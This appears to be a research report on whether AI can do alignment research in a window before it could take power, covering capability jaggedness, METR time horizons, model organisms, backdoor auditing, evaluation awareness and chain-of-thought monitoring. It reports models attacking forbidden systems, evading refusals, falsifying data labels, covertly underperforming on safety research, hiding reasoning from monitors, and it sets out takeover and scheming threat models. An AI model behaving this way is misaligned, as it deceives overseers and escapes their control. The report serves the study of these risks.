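The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that nothing makes progress halt at the human level. He compared AI progress to a train that runs through the station where people expect it to stop. If AI went from below the best human researchers to far above them in a few days, D could come almost immediately after U, or before it.

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* adds a reason why AI should pass the human level more easily than evolution could. The birth canal limited the size of the human brain, because it could only widen so far before people had trouble walking upright. But a developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, suggests that human intelligence may cover only a small part of the possible range, so AI would cross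 it quickly. In chess and Go, AI took only years to go from matching the best players to being far stronger. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a program that played Go against itself for about a day and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

AI may improve more slowly at alignment research than it has at games, because a program that plays against itself gets a clear result at the end of every game, and alignment research has no score as clear as that.

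Christiano agrees with Bostrom that there are probably no strong technological hurdles around the human level, and he expects AI to become wildly superhuman eventually. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what happens on the way. The window requires only that AI pass slowly enough through the range in which it is useful but cannot take over, so it can exist even if progress never halts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crossing this range takes six rounds of improvement. The window lasts a year if each round takes two months, but only six weeks if AI has sped up its own development so much that a round takes a week.

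In the discussion under *The Problem*, one participant suggested a more modest version of MIRI's claim, that within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive at a task, people usually can no longer compete with it. A critic answered that this would make the case for expecting an AI takeover much more complicated. If roughly human-level AIs existed for several years first, superintelligence would arrive in a world that already contained them. A handful of years would also be a substantial window, comparable to the four years OpenAI gave its Superalignment team.

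The models of 2026 fit Bostrom's point well. According to Conitzer, it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do soon. How long the passage will take is still unsettled. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Even Christiano, who expects AI to be useful before it is catastrophically dangerous, thought the step from AI with a large impact on the world to an unrecognisably transformed world would more likely take years than decades, with "a real chance that it's months".

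## Is there a definable point at which AI is "human-level"?

When Bostrom describes a train running through a station, he assumes that human level is a single point. Supporters of the bet make a similar assumption when they speak of "human-level" AI. The phrase suggests a system that can do what its developers' own researchers do but is still too weak to overpower them. If AI had a single level of ability, developers could watch it rise, stop near human level and do the work there.

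But AI's abilities don't all improve at the same rate, as Leike acknowledged in 2023. Researchers call this a jagged capability profile. A system with such a profile reaches human level at different times in different skills, so the bet depends on which skills get there first.

### Two attempts at a definition

Many researchers use "AGI" for roughly human-level AI, and two well-known attempts to define AGI measure it in different ways. "Levels of AGI" (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats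 everyone. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

This scheme replaces one human level with several, but someone still has to decide which tasks count and how many make "most". The 50th percentile of skilled adults is also a different standard for surgeons than for proofreaders. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scheme makes every system either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality.

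In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted the tests that psychologists use on people, and gave each ability 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but only four for visual processing and none for storing new long-term memories.

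*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average, like this total, lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine areas and no ability to store memories would score 90%. A geometric mean (multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root) would give GPT-5 zero instead of 57%. More testing of GPT-5 wouldn't settle which figure to use, because they are different ways of summarising the same uneven profile.

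Neither definition helps much in finding U or D. A well-educated adult usually can't do alignment research, so a system could score 100% and still be useless for it. A system could also be useful at a much lower score, since AI was already helping alignment researchers in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. None of their ten areas tests hacking or persuasion, so the score also doesn't show how close a system is to being able to take power.

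Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a measure of AI ability on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Even if everyone agreed where the human level was, a score slightly above it would not show how much more AI would have to improve to reach D.

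In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also doubt that human-level AI will arrive as a single transformative step. They think it may be more accurate to expect a series of changes in one field after another.

### How uneven the models of 2026 are

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. The Russian technology site iXBT cited two more figures from the report, for answering questions and for building environments, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

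| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

All five tasks are ordinary work at one company, and the highest rate is three times the lowest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

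The agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 20% of novel ones, and researchers raised the routine share from 10% to 65%, the overall rate would rise from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

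It isn't clear which way the mix of tasks moved. An earlier OpenAI report, published in September under the same main title and covering January to August, found notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. Those are the two tasks at the top of the table, so this growth would push the average up. The report also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, which would push it down. Some real improvement seems likely, but the doubling is not a reliable measure of it.

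The same agents look much better in a company survey. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. By that comparison, the AI is already more useful than a human colleague, though it fails on three-quarters of the serving code it tries to write alone.

People are still clearly ahead in judgement. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. The researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. Several said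 the agents lacked research taste and produced sloppy work that people had to check closely. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

METR found a similar weakness using its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result matters especially here because designing tests of AI systems is a large part of alignment research.

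Mathematics is at the other extreme. GPT-5 scored full marks on the mathematics portion of the AGI test in 2025, so the test could not measure further progress. Genewein and colleagues recount that by 2026, AI had produced a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check.

The difference probably comes from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. If this explanation is right, the jaggedness should follow a pattern, with skills that computers can check quickly arriving first.

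### How long a task, and how reliably?

METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring AI on a single scale based on human performance. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

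In May 2026 this figure reached about 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and caused some alarm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's 80% version of the chart looks much less dramatic. At 80%, the same model's horizon is about 4 hours.

If the odds of success follow METR's type of curve at every task length, those two figures imply that the odds equal 16 divided by the task's length in hours. The odds are even at 16 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 4 hours. They would reach 99 to 1 at about 10 minutes, though this is only an extrapolation because METR has no data at 99%. The same model might therefore count as human-level on 16-hour tasks or only on 10-minute ones, depending on the reliability required.

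The estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

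AI looks much weaker in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's 80% chart to recent models gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

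Part of this gap comes from the choice of human baseline. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even then, the difference would be more than threefold. Naam's comparison also relies on horizons for recent models that he extrapolated from their scores on a general index. But he is probably right that everyday work is harder than the benchmark, because researchers often delegate tasks that are unclear, connected to other work or difficult to grade.

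### The order in which skills arrive

The window can therefore be long, short or absent at the same average level of ability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer never changes what its systems can access, so only their skills matter. If research skill arrives in month 0 and the skills needed to seize power arrive in month 12, the window is 12 months. If hacking and strategy arrive in month 0 and are enough to seize power, but research skill doesn't arrive until month 8, there is no window, because the systems could seize power 8 months before they had research skill. The average across all skills could follow much the same path in both cases, so a developer watching only the average would not know which case it was in.

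Research and takeover both require a combination of skills. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that an agent working through a sequence of tasks needs a high chance of success at every one. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of ten steps has about a 60% chance of finishing. If its chance at one step falls to 25%, its chance of finishing falls to about 16%. One serious weakness can therefore make a system likely to fail, even if it is excellent at everything else.

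This favours the window, because people can do the steps of research that AI does badly. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, while agents write code and watch the training runs. So U can arrive when AI has only some of a researcher's skills. An AI trying to take power would have to handle the steps it does badly itself, or get people to help by paying or tricking them, so D should require a more complete set of skills.

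There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, D arrives when a takeover attempt has a real chance of success, and 16% would be a real chance. Second, Coey expects people to rearrange work into sequences of tasks that AI does well. An AI seeking power could do the same by choosing a route that avoided whatever it was bad at.

### Hacking before judgement

So far, AI has become skilled at hacking before developing comparable research judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It restricted the model to more secure research environments, and the model went on to receive a Critical cyber rating. Genewein and colleagues also cite a project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux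 kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could have let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control of it. The project was defensive, but an attacker would need the same skill to find the flaws. In the July break-ins, agents had already used such skills on real systems.

The example with the negative window has this order, which would be expected if AI first acquires the skills that can be checked automatically. Breaking into a computer is one of these because an attempt either works or doesn't, whereas nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was good.

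Even so, the actual window isn't negative. AI has already helped researchers a good deal without having good judgement of its own, because people supplied the judgement. And hacking alone isn't enough to take and hold power. An AI that seized a data centre would still depend on electricity, repairs and money, and the data centre's owners could cut the power. To keep control, the AI would have to anticipate what companies and governments would do, deceive or win over some of the people involved, and carry out a long plan against opposition. These tasks mostly require judgement, and there is no automatic check for training an AI to do them.

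METR's time horizons are poor evidence that AI can carry out a takeover. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledged between its original tasks and real ones. The tasks involved no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few required efficient use of limited resources. A takeover attempt would involve both. If AI is reliable for only minutes at a time in an office where people are trying to help it, it would probably struggle to carry out months of work against people trying to stop it.

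Hacking still brings D closer, even if it isn't sufficient. An AI that had escaped its developer's computers could wait elsewhere while its abilities, or those of its successors, improved. The reply is therefore a good reason to think that 2026 models cannot take over, but it weakens as models' other skills catch up with their hacking.

The harder problem is that judgement may be the last skill AI needs both to fully automate alignment research and to take over. Alignment research requires judgement to choose questions and recognise bad results, and a takeover requires it to plan against opponents. If one general improvement in judgement supplied both, the first AI that could replace human alignment researchers would also be the first that could take over, leaving hardly any time to get the very large gains before a takeover became possible. But judging experiments may be a different skill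 from predicting a government's response, in which case AI could acquire one well before the other. Evaluators could test both kinds of judgement in each new model to see whether they improve together.

### Choosing the profile

If the danger comes from combinations of skills, developers might build systems that never have the dangerous combination. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal by Mateusz from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, calls this target the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". Systems in this zone would have deliberately jagged profiles, with enough of the right skills to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but too few other skills to cause a catastrophe.

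One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It would need to understand the scientific literature, use search tools and design experiments. It would not need to be good at persuasion or at the computer engineering needed to copy itself elsewhere, so its developers would try to leave those skills out. As a second layer of protection, people could notice and interrupt harmful actions before the damage became unacceptable.

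Mateusz wrote in early 2025, when there was clear evidence that AI systems could have some skills without others. OpenAI's o1 model answered PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was an important tool for biologists but posed no threat of takeover. He recognised that general models might lose this unevenness as they improved, and thought developers might then be able to shape it deliberately.

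This is much harder to do for the skills that alignment research uses. Mateusz gives the example of a bounded software engineer that could write and test programs but couldn't escape, improve itself or deliberately plant flaws. But the Linux project suggests that an AI good enough at software will also be good at finding weaknesses in it. An alignment researcher would also need to know how AI systems deceive the people overseeing them, which is among the first things a cautious developer would want to leave out. Developers could instead restrict the surrounding system, for example by monitoring the model's reasoning, but Mateusz points out that this works only if the model is too weak to get around the restrictions.

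He therefore rules out using bounded AI to automate alignment research as a whole, because people understand the field too poorly to know which limits would be enough. He allows it for subtasks that people can reliably oversee or check. Monitoring training runs might be one, and agents already do it fairly well.

Commercial incentives are also against the proposal. According to Mateusz, the largest AI companies aren't interested in systems that are safe because of their limits. Even if developers adopted the proposal, the gain would be modest. If safe subtasks made up 60% of alignment work and AI did them instantly, the work would go at most 2.5 times as fast. That would be a material speed-up, but far less than the thousands of years of research in a week that Leike hoped for.

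## Does what is learned from AI with little power hold once it has more?

People could benefit from the window even if AI did little alignment research, because they could study working systems while mistakes could still be corrected. They could learn how misbehaviour arises, build ways to detect it and test corrections. But the bet depends on this knowledge still holding for stronger systems after D, the date when AI could take power irreversibly. Several of the researchers producing this knowledge doubt that all of it will still hold then.

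### What researchers study today

One method is to deliberately train a model to misbehave. Researchers call the result a model organism, after species such as fruit flies that biologists experiment on. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can check whether a detection method finds it. Transformer reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has written that such models provide "a testing ground for iteration".

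For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

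The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strictly not to confess. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect it might be harder to audit than any of the models they tested, because training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces.

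Researchers also study models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how far the success of this approach depends on how people build model organisms. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when military subjects came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then used four techniques to try to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity.

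In most cases, the training method substantially affected how easily the techniques found a model's quirk, which suggests that they don't simply detect what a model has learned. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, and generally much harder to find when one model picked it up by training on another's answers. Earlier successes at reading models' inner workings may therefore have depended heavily on unrealistically easy targets. However, the models tested were tiny and their quirks trivial, and larger models could be easier or harder to read.

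The third method is to give an ordinary model an opportunity to misbehave and see what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The model had to solve extremely difficult hacking problems by retrieving hidden text from a target system. OpenAI planted a second copy of the text in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI later added a warning that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

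### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty of alignment is going from such tests to the real situation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a gap between "before", when AI cannot yet kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it can. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. In this report's notation, the gap is at D. Their objection, applied to an AI that might be scheming, goes as follows.

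1. People can safely test an AI only while it cannot win by misbehaving. If it could win, the test might itself cause the catastrophe.
2. All safe tests therefore take place before D.
3. An aligned AI behaves well both before D and after it.
4. A scheming AI that understands its position also behaves well before D, because misbehaviour would only lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down. After D, it has no such reason.
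5. People would therefore see good behaviour before D in either case, and it can't tell them which kind of AI they have.

The fourth step assumes a model that schemes patiently and competently, and the models of 2026 don't. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted system in more than half of its attempts, although it had nothing lasting to gain. Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if good behaviour isn't, so developers learn a great deal while their models keep failing. The objection becomes serious when the failures stop, because a developer then has to work out whether the model behaves better or has become better at waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave.

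Researchers can also try to get around the first step by tricking a model into believing that it has a chance to get away with something, as OpenAI did with its planted system. Such a test could show before D what the model would do after D, but only if the model cannot tell that the opportunity is false.

The objection applies even if the AI isn't scheming. An AI may behave well for years because the situations in which it would behave badly have never come up, much as a clerk may seem honest because he has never had access to the safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this even though he is making the bet. Transformer quotes him as writing that problems seem particularly likely when AI goes from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things it could do, including deceiving people, expands radically at that point.

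### The sharp left turn

Soares gave a separate reason for doubt in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He argued that capability generalises further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour. He expected that an AI would at some point become good enough at general problem-solving to master fields nobody had trained it in, such as physics and bioengineering. At that moment, which he called the "sharp left turn", the training that had made it behave well would turn out to be shallow and would fail.

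Soares argued that an AI's false beliefs tend to get corrected in a way that its wrong aims do not. An AI with a false belief about physics will make wrong predictions and fail at what it is trying to do, whatever its aims are. This pushes any capable system towards the same accurate beliefs and useful methods. But an AI with slightly wrong aims can predict the world just as well as one with the right aims, so nothing outside its training corrects those aims. Soares compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people were intelligent enough, they invented contraception.

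The comparison is imperfect because evolution could not inspect people's motives or correct them during their lives, whereas developers can examine a model and retrain it at any time. But there are small examples of skill carrying over where restraint did not. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described one in a podcast interview with Tom Reed, recorded in June 2026. In about 2022, he worked on a DeepMind chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems.

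A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, found that good behaviour can also weaken. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers trained a model to follow written rules against deception, then trained it further only to perform well. Its deceptive actions increased again, and it referred to the rules less often.

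These cases support the claim that alignment can lag behind capability. They don't show that it will collapse all at once, and people were able to notice both failures. Tests of Astra, which is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest that alignment can also keep up. OpenAI wrote several of these tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have practised on them. In one, a second AI refuses permission for an action, and the model can stop, look for a safer method or try to evade the refusal. Sol tried to evade it 5% of the time, and Astra never did. In another, models met barriers such as "access denied" errors. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Astra's restraint carried over to unfamiliar situations better than Sol's did.

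This is some evidence against Soares, though only for steps of this size. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not count on the pattern continuing. At the launch, he told reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### Can each generation test the next?

Researchers who expect gradual progress, such as Leike and Garriga-Alonso, reply that developers can move from less powerful to more powerful AI in small steps. At each step, they can predict how a slightly stronger model will behave, build it, and check the prediction. A method that has worked on ten generations, each stronger than the one before, deserves more trust on the next generation than a method that has worked on only one.

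This reply works well for problems that grow along with capability. If each model is a little more inclined than the last to cheat on hard tasks, developers can see the trend and act on it. The reply works less well for problems that appear only past a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would try to take power only if it thought its chance of success was above 50%, and that four successive models have chances of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 60%. The first three behave perfectly, so developers see no worsening trend in behaviour before the fourth model tries to take power.

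For this to happen without warning, every model would have to judge its own chances well. A model that wrongly put its chance of success at 60% would try too early and fail, and people would learn what it wanted. Developers run huge numbers of copies of their models, so there should be many opportunities for such a mistake. Gradualists can therefore reasonably expect failed attempts before a successful one, unless the models' judgement is excellent by then. But people could not conclude much from an absence of attempts.

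Some kinds of behavior also cannot appear until a system is capable of them. If a model can work alone for only a day, developers cannot observe how it would pursue a plan over several months. Until they have a model that can do so, they can only predict its behavior from shorter tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Both the planted opportunities and the generation-by-generation checks depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines their reliability. Rodriguez (2026) points out that if an AI knows it is in a test and behaves well, people can't tell whether it is safe or only behaving that way because it is being tested.

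Models' awareness of being evaluated was already growing in 2025. During an experimental OpenAI training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that September, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Their study also showed that this awareness affects what models do. The Decoder reports that training against deception had cut covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. The training also made o3 and a smaller model write more explicitly about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those thoughts from the written reasoning and rarer when they added such thoughts. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested.

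By September 2026, awareness of being evaluated was common. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments, and OpenAI published the results. At high reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples included reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

Astra had behaved much better in those tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that Astra showed so much evaluation awareness that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI's November report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records even more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

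Critics have raised the same doubt about Astra's perfect score on the planted hacking target. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the set-up was contrived and probably easy to recognise, and that in at least half of its attempts Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. In OpenAI's less damaging account, this reasoning was mostly about whether the hacking problem was deliberately impossible, and it was GPT-5.6 Sol, which often attacked the target, that reasoned about the trap.

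OpenAI has better evidence from a more realistic test. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent and had each model produce the next step in a simulated copy of the original workspace. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's steps as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown it. When a judge had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So Astra's improvement probably does not come only from behaving well in tests that it recognised. However, OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model wrote that it might be in a test, and a model may notice a test without writing so.

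A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted real flaws in it, so it might have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. But AISI could not dismiss the result, because other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated.

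Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scheming model never misbehaves in tests it recognises and misbehaves in 10% of the others. The table shows how its chance of getting through 100 independent tests without being caught depends on how many it recognises.

| Tests it recognises | Chance of passing all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 95 | 59% |

A scheming model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gains little from recognising half of them, because developers can run more. If it recognises nearly all of them, a clean record is almost worthless as evidence that it is safe. A more patient schemer, which would misbehave only if it could actually take power, would pass every test that did not offer it a convincing chance to do so, even if it did not recognise the test.

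### Reasoning that people can no longer follow

When people can learn little from a model's behaviour, they can look at how it reached its decision. The easiest way is to read its written chain of thought. Garriga-Alonso relied on this when he argued that nobody had seen current models scheming in their chains of thought. This method has become less reliable with Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor.

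OpenAI says that in the tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, most of the decline came from its "shorter, less informative" reasoning. Sometimes it wrote almost nothing. When it wrote more, a monitor could usually judge its conduct about as well as Sol's, though in a few tests its reasoning still left out what had influenced its answer. Astra also needs written reasoning less than earlier models did. AISI's tests suggest that it may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as they could without writing any.

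Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When Astra was asked a history question and told to think about anything else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered correctly. In one test, learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could be enough to make Astra write disproportionately less.

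Monitoring still catches a lot of misbehavior. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so on problems that require long written reasoning, that reasoning would probably reveal what it was doing. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems, a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible, with access to both reasoning and actions, missed almost nothing. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to catch, because a monitor with access only to a poor result can't easily tell whether the model was unwilling or unable to do better. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

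Something close to this then happened. AISI's tests before the launch had found no instances of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to. In November, OpenAI reported that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when coding tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were described as capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, also by Mowshowitz, recounts how researchers first noticed the problem in their daily work. In most of those sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. OpenAI had no evidence that it was strategic, and one of its researchers thought the model might find such tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them.

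Study could therefore stop being useful well before D. A model might be unable to take power or leave the computers it runs on, yet recognise almost every test and write down little of its thinking. People would still be safe from it, and perhaps have another year before anyone built something that could overpower them, but they could run a hundred more tests in that year and learn hardly anything new about its goals. OpenAI warned in September that if the decline continued in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

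People could still watch models doing real work, which is how the underperformance came to light, and build tests out of real tasks. They could also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, a method that does not rely on what the model writes. But Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that this method is not yet a dependable replacement.

### The step past human level

Irving, who now runs research at a new nonprofit called Resolution, told Reed that the leading companies have much the same plan. They train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise models, and monitor everything closely. He thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes better than the people supervising it.

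Irving has been having this argument for years. In 2018 or 2019, he and Amodei sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving accepts that stronger models may generalise better, but he thinks the companies rely on this too much. He also points out that when a capabilities experiment fails, the developer gets a weak model, notices and tries again, but a bad enough alignment failure might not allow a second attempt.

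People who are more optimistic about gradual progress share some of this concern. According to Transformer, Hubinger thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will handle this. Greenblatt said that methods for using AI to oversee AI had so far worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

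Irving's phase shift need not happen at D. An AI could become better than its supervisors at judging research while it was still confined to a few machines and unable to take over. People would then cross part of the gap inside the window, and could compare what happened with what they had predicted. The supervisors could no longer fully check the work, but people might still survive a failure.

Resolution plans to study the problems that arise above human level in advance, using mathematical models and scaled-down experiments designed to reproduce them. Irving thinks that even a negative result would help, because if researchers could show that a training method runs into a fundamental obstacle, companies would have a reason to abandon it before trying it on a system they could not correct. The weakness of this approach is that researchers have to decide which features of a superhuman system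 to build into the small version, though nobody has yet seen such a system.

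## Can AI do alignment research that humans can still check?

The bet's second condition is that people can get useful work out of AI systems before anyone knows whether those systems are aligned. To do this, people must be able to tell good research from bad. Otherwise they won't know which results to act on, and they will struggle to train the AI to do better, because training requires judging its results.

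### Three kinds of research

Some research is much easier to judge than other research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds by the checks available to people.

| Kind of research | How people judge a result | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | By whether a precise measurement improved | Lowering the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on tests |
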